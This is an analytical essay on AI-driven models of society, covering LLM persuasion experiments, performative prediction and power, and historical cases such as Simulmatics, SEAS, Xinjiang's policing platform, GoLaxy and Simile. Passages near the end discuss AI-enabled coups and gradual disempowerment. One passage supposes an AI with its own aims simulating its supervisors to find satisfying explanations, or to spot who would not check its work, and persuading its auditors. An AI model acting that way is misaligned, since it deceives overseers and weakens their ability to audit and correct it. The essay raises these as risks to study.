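In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried a similar method in conversation. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. On a 100-point scale of agreement, this added 2.3 points to the effect of open models and an average of 0.6 points to that of the leading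 commercial models. An operator doesn't need a large budget to use the method. It raised the effect of one small model, which can run on a laptop, from about six points to nine, level with a version of GPT-4o.

Choosing whom to contact can matter as much as choosing what to say. Suppose a pharmacy has 1,000 customers and time to call 100 of them, and 50 would keep taking their medicine only if someone called. Random calls reach five of those 50 on average. If a model can produce a list on which one name in five is such a customer, the calls reach 20. The customers most likely to stop taking their medicine may be the wrong ones to call, since many of them would stop even if called.

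When an operator uses similar lists to refuse or watch people, its mistakes are harder to see. An insurer doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have stayed healthy. A police force that watches one district more closely will record more offences there, even if people in other districts commit just as many.

A seller who knows the most each customer would pay can charge each of them almost that much. Suppose four customers would pay up to $6, $10, $14 and $20 for a medicine that costs the pharmacy nothing extra to supply. The best single price is $10, which three of them pay, for a total of $30. If the pharmacy knows all four limits, it can collect up to $50. The customer who can pay only $6 then gets the medicine, while the other three together pay up to $14 more. If a rival sells to anyone for $8, personal prices bring in no more than $30. The pharmacy can also lose a sale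 if its estimate is even a dollar too high.

Predicting opposition before it organises could be valuable to a government, but it is difficult. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a crowd of 100 people, one might protest alone, another might join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on, until all 100 are protesting. Without the person who needed one companion, the protest stops at one. A government that could identify that person could keep the protest to one person by arresting or bribing them. But a model that slightly misjudges the same person may predict 100 protesters when there will be one. A government that knows its model can make such errors may act against everyone who might start a protest, including many who never would.

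Simulations of how influence spreads don't yet offer much help. Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues simulated a mayoral election in an invented town and told one agent to spread disinformation for a candidate (*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, 2024). The other candidate's lead soon disappeared when there were 20 agents, but the manipulator made little difference when there were 100. The lead also faded in the run without a manipulator, so the experiment shows little about the effect of manipulation in the simulated town, and even less about its effect in real towns.

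An operator can also use a model to claim authority for a decision, even if the model is inaccurate. Luo and colleagues argue that a simulation can turn a political question, such as who should bear the cost of a policy, into a technical one. Legislators and residents who can't examine the simulation's assumptions have to defer to the modellers and whoever commissioned them. Responsibility also becomes hard to assign, because the developer, the commissioning body and the policymaker can blame one another. Bonagiri and colleagues add that officials may consult simulated citizens instead of real ones.

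The operator can also choose among results. If an official wants to close a clinic and each run of a simulator has a 10% chance of supporting closure, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent runs will support it. If the official publishes only that run, readers can't tell that there were 19 others.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

In all these cases, the prediction affects what people do. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant may fail to repay a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Other predictions make themselves less likely to come true, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both kinds.

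An ordinary test measures a model's error on data that already exist. Perdomo and colleagues instead measure it on the behaviour that follows when someone uses the model:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The symbol θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) is the distribution of people's circumstances and behaviour once the operator acts on that model's predictions. The function ℓ gives the error on one case Z, and E means the average. The settings affect both the predictions and the people being predicted, so an operator can reduce the average error by describing people better or by changing how they behave.

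The following figures are invented, but the equations come from one of their examples. A pharmacy uses a model to predict how likely its high-risk customers are to stop taking their medicine. If staff ignored the predictions, 70% of the group would stop. But staff make less effort with customers they expect to lose, so for every five percentage points by which the prediction exceeds 50%, another 1% of the group stops. The first model predicts 70%, and 74% stop. The pharmacy retrains the model on that result, so it now predicts 74%, and 74.8% stop. With further retraining, the prediction and the outcome both settle at 75%.

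Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find the average prediction correct, although five of every 100 customers stopped only because of the predictions. A stable model also does not necessarily have the lowest error. If the model predicted 83%, about 77% would stop, and the average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183 because customers would behave more alike. An operator that chose its model by squared error would therefore prefer one that overstated the risk and drove more customers away.

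### Measuring an operator's power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn this influence into a measure of the operator. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that an operator can cause with the actions available to it:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

The sum runs over every person u in the set U, and F is the set of actions the operator could take. The term z(u) is the person's present behaviour, z_f(u) is what it would be after action f, and dist is the chosen measure of the difference. E averages over chance, and "sup" takes the largest effect of any action. In this invented example, a pharmacy has three customers and can either raise its price or send reminders. The figures are refills per year from any pharmacy.

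| Customer | Now | After a price rise | After reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Ben | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Carla | 6 | 0 | 7 |

The price rise changes refills by 0 for Ana, 3 for Ben and 6 for Carla, an average of 3. Reminders change them by 3, 0 and 1, an average of 1.3. If the pharmacy must treat everyone alike, its performative power is 3 refills. If it can send Ana reminders and raise the price for Ben and Carla, its power rises to 4. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of a market with one firm, full personalisation gives the firm the most power it can have.

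An operator has less power when people have alternatives. If a shop across the road keeps the old price, Ben and Carla can buy their medicine there and keep taking it. The price rise then changes nobody's total, and the pharmacy's power falls to 1.3. In the market model, power can't exceed a fixed multiple of how much more people gain from the service than from their next best option. If a video platform is worth $50 a month to someone who makes videos and its closest rival is worth $40, that person will put at most $10 worth of effort a month into adapting to the platform's ranking system. With no rival, the limit would be $50.

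When two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero. This assumes that people can switch freely, which they seldom can with a benefits office, an employer or a platform that all their friends use. Firms that collude can regain the power of a monopoly.

The measure also separates learning about people from steering them. Hardt and colleagues show that an operator with little performative power can't do much better than training its model on past data. A powerful operator may improve its accuracy by making people more predictable, for example by recommending the same few videos to everyone. So if accuracy rises after a platform changes its design, an assessor should check whether the model improved or the users' choices narrowed.

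An assessor can set a lower limit on an operator's power by measuring the effect of any one available action, such as swapping the first two items in a ranking, without knowing everything else the operator could do. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, notes that investigators can use the measure to judge what a platform could plausibly do and to quantify what it has already done. The result depends on which actions and behaviour the assessor includes. It measures change rather than harm, so the helpful reminders in the example also count as power.

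A small average change can involve many people. If a message adds half a percentage point to a candidate's support among ten million voters, the candidate gains 0.005 × 10,000,000 = 50,000 votes. If all of them come from the only other candidate, the gap between the two changes by 100,000 votes. Performative power may be greater than half a point, because it includes changes in both directions. A message that attracts 2% of voters and drives away 1.5% produces the same net gain of 50,000 votes but changes the votes of 350,000 people. These figures assume that everyone receives the message. If one voter in ten does, the net gain is 5,000.

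### What the persuasion experiments found

Of these mechanisms, persuasion has the best evidence. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The typical conversation moved opinion by about nine points out of 100. Models moved opinion by 8.3 points when given a basic instruction to be persuasive and by 10.6 when told to supply facts and evidence. One version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier version of about the same size because its developer had trained it differently.

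The more persuasive methods often produced less accurate claims. When instructed to use information, the newer GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The evidence suggests that making more claims did more to persuade people than making false ones.

Later work compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, who had prepared for weeks and could win cash prizes, shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. The best-performing human group was debaters who had practised against the AI. The AI lost its advantage over them when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits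 and 12 with them. A chatbot also raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A campaign that persuades people a week before an election may not need the effect to last longer, but one meant to change a country's views would have to keep talking to people.

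Opinions are also a poor guide to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) with 14,779 British adults, who could sign real petitions in their own names. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature, though it still raised signing by 16 percentage points.

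Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. An operator can therefore use a model of society to find the people who already agree and concentrate on getting them to act.

### How much personal data adds

These experiments mostly measure general persuasive skill, which an operator can have without any model of the listener. Personalisation is a closer test of what knowledge about a person adds. The 2025 experiments tried putting people's initial views into the prompt, training chatbots on personal data, and using such data to select replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Even this small average would matter at scale. If it carried over to votes, it would amount to 43,000 votes among ten million people, close to the example of 50,000.

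Studies of microtargeting, or tailoring messages to people's characteristics, mostly find that it makes messages only slightly more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's politics and demographics did no better overall than its best general message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* likewise found that tailoring had no clear advantage over a single generic message. According to MIT News, David Rand and colleagues found that choosing messages by one attribute worked as well as choosing them by several.

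By contrast, a simulation in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, based on experiments with messages matched to personality, suggests that better matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. However, the experiments measured how persuasive people found a message, not whether it changed their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such ratings seldom correspond to actual persuasion.

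A wrong profile can be worse than none. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse in both. If a correct profile adds one point and a wrong one subtracts two, personalisation helps on average only when more than two in three profiles are correct. Many of the inferences an operator can buy may not be that accurate.

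This evidence counts against the fear that a few facts about a voter reveal a hidden weakness. It is weaker evidence about systems with rich data, because the 2025 experiments used people's opinions, their short explanations and nine facts such as age and party. None of the experiments described here gave the persuader a two-hour interview, years of purchases or access to someone's mailbox. An operator can also use such data to set a personal price or refuse an applicant, neither of which requires changing anyone's mind.

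### Reasons to expect less power outside experiments

Participants in these studies agreed to talk, and many received payment. Outside a study, an operator first has to get people's attention. Chen and colleagues used Meta's platforms to advertise conversations with a political chatbot and offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

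Their comparison favours the chatbots because it assumes that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, while a conversation keeps all of it. The median expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14%, which would reduce the cost of advertising from $100 to about $7 per voter. Their chatbots were also only about as persuasive as human videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer chatbots and found an effect of 0.203 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.135 for human persuasion. This weakens the sceptical argument that chatbots are no more persuasive than people, but getting people to talk to them remains a problem.

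*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers should pay more attention to how many people a message reaches. By that measure, a company that already has a billion users is more worrying than a campaign that has to pay for every conversation. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) adds that a single advertisement is a tiny share of the political messages someone meets in a lifetime, so the total effect could be large even if each message has a small one. Small effects don't guarantee a large total, though, because later messages may repeat earlier ones and the effects may fade before they add up.

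Competition can cancel some of an operator's influence. If one party's messages persuade 2% of voters and its rival's persuade 1.8%, the first party's net gain is 0.2 percentage points. Competition protects the election result better than the voters, who still face two operators trying to change their minds.

People may also resist once they know that someone is predicting or targeting them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of messages tailored to personality. But in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026), which reports two studies with about 3,200 Americans, a short warning before the conversation cut the AI's persuasive effect by about 46%. Neither warning made people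 immune, and the results may differ because of what the warnings told people or the kind of persuasion involved.

People can thwart a model's predictions and still be subject to its operator's power. For example, someone who stops looking up symptoms online because an insurer might find out makes the insurer's model less accurate. But the insurer has changed that person's behaviour, perhaps harming their health, and that change would count as power under Hardt and colleagues' measure.

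### Hayek, Scott and the limits of central knowledge

Two older arguments suggest that no operator can know a society well enough to run it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows that one supplier is unreliable, and a nurse knows that one patient won't take pills before breakfast. Nobody writes most of this down, and much of it would be out of date before it reached a planner. Prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

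AI weakens this argument because phones, payment systems and personal agents now record many of these details, and a language model can read the nurse's notes. But some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people make a choice. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know, such as which product people will buy. The Stanford twins' failure to predict individual choices in games for real money suggests this is still a serious obstacle. Rivals and customers with AI of their own can also change their behaviour faster, so a planner has more changes to track.

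Hayek's argument is stronger against planning than against manipulation. A planner needs to know about millions of goods and people to set sensible prices for a whole economy, while a pharmacy can overcharge one patient knowing only that the patient can't do without the medicine and has nowhere else to buy it.

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify what they govern so that officials can count, tax and control it. For example, governments imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and uniform land registers. In another example, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, which were easier to measure and harvest. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had removed plants and animals that kept the soil healthy. Officials make similar mistakes with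 people when they ignore local, practical knowledge that doesn't fit their categories.

Governments arguably simplified their records of people because clerks could handle only a few categories. A language model can work with a long interview in the person's own words, so a government no longer has to reduce someone to a line in a register. This helps only if the system keeps the detail, which Light Society, with its 10,000 profiles, did not.

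A richer description also doesn't stop officials from changing society to suit the model. The foresters changed the forest as well as their records of it. A benefits office could likewise make claimants shop through a single app because that would make their spending easier to predict. Simplified records also used to protect people, since officials couldn't easily control what the records left out. If AI removes that limit, governments may make fewer blunders like those Scott described and have more power over individuals.

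### Who else has the model

When only one operator has an accurate model, others can't easily tell what the operator knows or detect the model's errors. A government could use the model to find out which concession would divide its opponents, while they would have to guess how the government would respond. The advantage may belong to the model's supplier rather than its user. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study of expert persuaders that an AI's developer could decide which positions it will argue for, even if every campaign can use it.

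The most extreme concern is that a small group could use AI to seize a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who try to take power have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. If AI could do those jobs, these people could no longer block a takeover by refusing. The three worry that a few leaders could have sole access to the most capable systems, that systems could obey one leader rather than the law, and that someone could secretly build loyalties into them.

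A model of society could help such a group identify which officers would resist or which justification the public would accept, but it would probably not be enough by itself. Coups are rare, so there is little data on how a particular army would behave in one, and the group would still need forces to occupy buildings. The danger depends mostly on how far AI replaces the people who could refuse to take part. Better predictions would matter more to a group that already had such AI, because it would have fewer people's reactions to predict.

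If rivals and the public also have the model, the operator loses some of this advantage. Residents could rerun a council's simulation with different assumptions, and journalists could check whether a company's prices depend on what it infers about customers. But giving everyone a model of named individuals would also give it to stalkers, employers and insurers. Wider access is much safer if the model can answer questions only about groups, though someone could still use it to find the most effective way to deceive a group.

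Even with wide access to AI, people could gradually lose influence over governments and companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, this loss of influence could happen without a coup and without any system disobeying its instructions. Competition may make this worse, since an organisation that keeps people in charge could lose to one that doesn't.

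Models of society could speed up one part of this process. A government consults its citizens partly to find out what they want and what they will tolerate. If a simulator can predict both, officials have less reason to ask, and citizens lose a chance to bargain or object. Voters can still remove a government that doesn't consult them, and laws can require consultation, but these protections depend on people keeping enough influence to defend them.

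An AI system that pursues its own ends could, with enough freedom, become the operator itself. It might simulate its supervisors to learn which explanation would satisfy them or who would be least likely to check its work. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a system with harmful aims could persuade the people who audit it. Humans chose what the AI argued for in their experiments, so the results are evidence that AI can persuade people, but not that it would do so for its own purposes. The participants were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is a reason not to let an audit depend on a conversation with the system under review.

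## What governments, campaigns and companies have done with such models

Political campaigns, armies and companies have used computer models of populations for more than sixty years. The builders often left good records of whom they modelled and what they advised. It is much harder to find out whether the advice changed anything, partly because people selling a model tend to claim credit for whatever happened next. A regulator told that a proposed system has worked elsewhere should ask who measured the effect.

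### Simulmatics and the 1960 election

The Simulmatics Corporation opened in New York in 1959 to help the Democratic Party win back the White House. The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction* recounts that the company took 100,000 survey responses from the polling firms Gallup and Roper and sorted voters into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". It could then estimate how a candidate's move would affect the electoral vote by combining each type's likely reaction with the number of such voters in each state. Bunk's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future* reprints an example from the founder, Ed Greenfield, and the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. In their example, a strong civil rights speech might lose 2% to 3% of the vote in Southern states that the Democrats would carry anyway, but gain half a percent in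 a crucial Northern state.

Simulmatics wrote three reports for John F. Kennedy's campaign. One dealt with his Catholicism, which worried many Protestant voters. It advised him to confront the prejudice openly, since he had already lost most of the votes he would lose to it. According to the blog Chicago Boyz, open confrontation was predicted to move eleven states with 122 electoral votes away from Kennedy and bring him six states with 132, a net gain of only ten. The six states averaged 22 votes each, so if the model was wrong about just one state of that size, the strategy would have lost more electoral votes than it gained.

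Less than three weeks after the campaign received the report, Kennedy spoke about the subject to a gathering of ministers in Houston. The report and the speech are both well documented, but the connection between them is not. The historian Jill Lepore, who wrote a book about the company, found that much of its advice was already common wisdom among Kennedy's advisers. In KETR's *'If Then' Examines Early Fears That Computers Would Manipulate Voters* (2020), she says there is no way to know whether Kennedy would have done the same things anyway.

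The Kennedy campaign and Simulmatics also had reasons to mislead the public. According to a review carried by GPB, Kennedy's press secretary denied that the campaign had used the machine. Simulmatics claimed credit for the victory. The *Harper's* article that made its "People Machine" famous was by a friend of Greenfield's who had edited reports for the company and later ran its public relations.

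Simulmatics's later work went badly. The Pentagon hired the company to study public opinion in Vietnam, but its American staff there didn't learn Vietnamese, and the Defense Department closed the project in 1967. The company also predicted that violence would break out in Rochester, New York, at about 11 p.m. on Sunday 23 July. According to The New Republic, it isn't clear whether a riot took place. Simulmatics insisted that one had, and that the police had defused it. An operator who accepts such explanations can never find out that a model is wrong, because a quiet night is credited to the police rather than counted against the prediction.

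Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970. Newton Minow, an adviser to an earlier Democratic candidate, had seen the original proposal in 1959 and thought that it "(a) cannot work, (b) is immoral, (c) should be declared illegal". The company's failures support his first objection, but they are weak evidence about current systems, which have far more data than the surveys Simulmatics sorted into 480 types.

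### Military simulations of Baghdad and Afghanistan

The US military's best-known attempt was SEAS, the Synthetic Environment for Analysis and Simulation, which researchers at Purdue University developed and the company Simulex sold. *Sentient world* (Baard, 2007) reported that SEAS covered 62 countries, with each simulated person standing for about 100 real ones. Alok Chaturvedi, who led the work, wanted its successor to include one simulated person for everybody on Earth. Each would have a real person's recorded details, such as birth date, job title and dog ownership, but not their name. In a small town, those details would often identify the person.

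In 2006 the military used SEAS in Urban Resolve 2015, a $22 million exercise set in a simulated Baghdad. According to Nextgov's *Baghdad reduced to bytes* (2006), the simulation contained every building in the city and two million people, vehicles and other entities. More than 100 staff played the coalition, the insurgents, and the Iraqi forces and civilians. They compared the American force of 2005 with one that had planned upgrades and one that had experimental equipment. SEAS simulated how residents, leaders and the media would respond to events such as a truck bomb.

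In the exercise, the simulated public's opinion of coalition forces helped determine whether residents of a district would give them intelligence, according to the project's draft concept paper, *Sentient World Simulation (SWS)* (2006). That is plausible, but if the modellers misjudged how a raid affects opinion, the troops would receive too much or too little intelligence, which would distort the apparent value of their equipment. That January, the National Research Council had reported a lack of evidence that the political, economic and social factors used by the military fully and accurately described Baghdad.

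From March 2007, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan used a version of SEAS to support its planning. The main account, *Continuous Validation Framework* (Chaturvedi, Mellema and colleagues, 2008), comes from the vendor. It describes a model of 34 provinces and 398 districts, with public attitudes on a scale from 0 to 7. The modellers had to improvise many inputs. For example, they estimated people's freedom of movement from how long it took to reach public transport.

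NATO wanted data no more than 30 days old, but opinion surveys appeared only every eight to twelve months. For most of the year, an officer who looked up current opinion in Helmand therefore saw the model's estimate. The company's analysts also added Taliban and al-Qaeda actions that they considered likely but had no specific reports of. They adjusted the simulated economy until its growth matched the International Monetary Fund's figures. When simulated and surveyed opinion followed different trends, they recalibrated the model and reran it until they were satisfied.

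Such adjustments can improve a model, but matching the data used to adjust it is not evidence that it can predict anything. An independent test would have required freezing the model in March and recording its forecast for the next survey before that survey appeared. The company also gives no example of a decision that a commander changed because of SEAS.

A wider review of how analysts used models in Iraq and Afghanistan suggests that this problem was common, though it does not name SEAS (RAND 2014). Models helped with supplies and with protecting troops from roadside bombs, and commanders credited this work with saving many lives. But RAND found little evidence that models helped commanders judge whether they were winning or decide how many troops they needed. The data were poor, and nobody had a validated theory connecting military actions to the outcome of the war. If a vendor cites the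 military's experience, a buyer should ask which of these uses the proposed one resembles.

### Policing in Xinjiang

The Chinese authorities' system in Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, collects data about the region's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. It is much simpler than a population simulator, but the harm it has caused is far better documented. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained the mobile app that officials use with the platform and, with help from the security firm Cure53, reverse-engineered it to see which information it requested and which behaviour it treated as suspicious. This behaviour included using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal and leaving one's registered area without police permission.

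The platform sends an official a name, and the official questions the person and records the result. This doesn't require predicting what the person will do next year. Human Rights Watch found that the authorities sent some of the people the platform flagged to political education camps.

A leaked police bulletin records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and that officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to what they called education and training and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the bulletin in 2019 as part of its *China Cables*. The Chinese government dismissed the leaked documents as fabricated.

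Neither the app nor the bulletin shows that the people flagged were planning violence. Officials detained them because the platform had flagged them, yet the authorities could easily treat the detentions as proof that the platform finds dangerous people. The case also shows why an assessor shouldn't judge a system's danger by its sophistication. A rule about electricity use is a very poor model of a person, but someone can still lose their freedom if the police act on it and nobody can appeal.

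### GoLaxy's profiles

GoLaxy, a Chinese company, publicly offers to collect data and analyse opinion for businesses and the government. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed internal documents in which, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database, the company claimed it could reshape public opinion on the government's behalf. Its system collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles, generates messages to suit those profiles and spreads them through invented personas.

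According to Goldstein and Benson's essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy had profiles of more than 5,000 accounts for Taiwan and charts of government institutions, with their political tendencies, attitudes to China and GPS coordinates. GoLaxy also had profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures and at least 117 members of Congress, all of them Republicans according to The Record.

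There is less evidence of what the company did with them. According to Lawfare, the documents refer to operations aimed at Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024. GoLaxy denies providing technical support for activities in either place. When the story broke, Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security has since released an archive of them, *The GoLaxy Documents*, so other researchers can examine the claims. The Vanderbilt researchers believed GoLaxy was preparing to expand into the United States, but found that its active operations seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific.

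A company may exaggerate in documents that promote its own system, as Simulmatics did. Even if GoLaxy ran every operation it described, it may not have changed anyone's vote. In most experiments, tailoring a message to its reader made it only slightly more persuasive, so the psychological profiles may matter less than the number of convincing personas. But profiles have uses besides persuasion. A list of officials and their attitudes to China could help someone decide whom to recruit or threaten.

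It is also unclear who the operator is. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government controls the company directly. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes an industry in which the Chinese state relies on private firms for censorship, surveillance and propaganda. Direct control may make little practical difference, since an official who buys such a service chooses the questions without owning the company.

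### Joined government records in the United States

US government agencies have long held tax, health, benefit and immigration records separately. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, that told agencies to share and consolidate unclassified data. The stated purpose was to prevent fraud and waste, but immigration enforcement soon became one of the main uses.

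In April 2025 the US tax authority agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the tax authority matched about 47,000, fewer than 4%. A federal judge blocked the arrangement that November. In December another judge allowed the health department to give immigration officials basic details, including addresses, from Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

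ICE has also bought software to use such records. In 2025 it agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which helps it select people for deportation and track their cases. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which displays potential targets on a map, opens a file on each one and scores how likely their address is to be current.

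These tools predict where someone lives. These accounts don't show that ICE simulates how immigrants would respond to a policy, the use that worried Luo and colleagues, but a developer would need the same kind of joined records to build such a simulation. Danish researchers built life2vec with linked income and health registers under rules that forbid automated decisions about individuals. ICE wants linked records in order to act against individuals, and people who know this may stop filing tax returns or seeing a doctor. The records would then become less accurate, and those people would lose care or break the law to stay out of them.

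Joined records are of limited use if officials have to read them one at a time, but language models can read them automatically. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in such surveillance, which it called illegal, but would accept no restrictions beyond the law.

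Amodei pointed out that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law would still allow officials to analyse those records with AI. The Pentagon's strongest argument is that elected governments, rather than suppliers, should decide how a country defends itself. A company could also change its terms in the middle of an operation.

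The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models could be a security risk. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

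The public record of this dispute shows that the Pentagon refused to rule out using Claude to watch Americans on a large scale, but it contains no evidence that the Pentagon has done so. It also shows that a supplier's conditions are a weak safeguard against a government that can punish the supplier and buy elsewhere.

### Companies that sell simulated people

Simile raised $200 million in July 2026, less than six months after raising $100 million. Its clients include CVS Health, the consulting firm Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront. Simile's chief executive, Joon Sung Park, describes a typical project in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*. A client names a population it wants to understand. Simile then works with a polling firm such as Gallup to find real people, questions them and builds a twin of each. The client can ask the twins further questions through a website.

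Park describes the problem as choosing the best questions for a short session, perhaps 15 minutes. The earlier Stanford results make this seem feasible, since twins built from a fifth of each interview were only slightly less accurate. But a new set of questions would still need testing. The origin of Simile's first model is also unclear. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* reports that the company built it from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people. That closely resembles the Stanford study, whose interviews are for academic use only.

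Simile supplied 400,000 twins for CVS Health's project on medicines. The Star does not report how many more patients took their medicine afterwards, which is the result that would matter to a regulator. A randomised trial in CVS's pharmacies could measure this.

Park told the newspaper that Simile charges partly by the number of twins. This gives the company a reason to promote larger panels, although a million twins may reveal little more than a well-chosen thousand. Using clients' own records could matter more to the people represented. Park says clients have asked how to do this, and gives CVS Health's 90 million customers as an example. He says it would have to be done responsibly and ethically. Those customers gave their details to collect a prescription, and whether CVS may reuse those details is partly a legal question.

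*The Simulation Company* says that Simile's clients also use its simulations to rehearse earnings calls, model the outcome of lawsuits and test policy changes. Simile hopes to simulate "trillions of interacting decisions across individuals, organizations, cultures, and states". Like Chaturvedi in 2007, it eventually wants to model everyone on Earth. Park imagines using such a model to study bank runs or the early signs of a collapsing democracy. In both cases, people react to what others do, whereas CVS Health's project on medicines questioned its twins separately. Success at market research would therefore be weak evidence that Simile can predict a bank run.

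Aaru reached a valuation of nearly $1 billion in December 2025. *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human* (Renbarger, 2026) reports that Aaru trains its agents on public and proprietary data, mostly customer service calls and other recorded conversations. People who call a company about a faulty product probably don't expect their calls to be used to train simulated consumers. Aaru's rivals include Artificial Societies, Helm and Rehearsals. Constellation Systems, which has raised $10 million, wants to combine data on behaviour, neural signals and physiology, so it would hold much more sensitive data than a survey company does.

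These investments show that clients and investors expect the simulations to be useful, but not that a simulation led to a better decision than a survey would have. Clients could find out cheaply by running both on the same question for a year and recording whose predictions were closer to actual sales.

### Epidemic simulations that informed decisions

The best-documented public use came during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. Their model placed simulated people in households, schools and workplaces, where they could infect one another. It predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if there were no controls and people did not change their behaviour. It also predicted that isolating the sick, quarantining their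 households and protecting older people would roughly halve the deaths, but that patients would still need at least eight times as many hospital beds as were available.

The British government asked people to avoid non-essential contact on the day the report appeared, and ordered a lockdown a week later. The report was not the only cause, since ministers had seen Italy's hospitals fill up and officials had begun to question the existing strategy some days before. But government advisers had been receiving the modellers' estimates throughout, so the case that the estimates influenced the decision is much stronger than the case for Simulmatics' influence.

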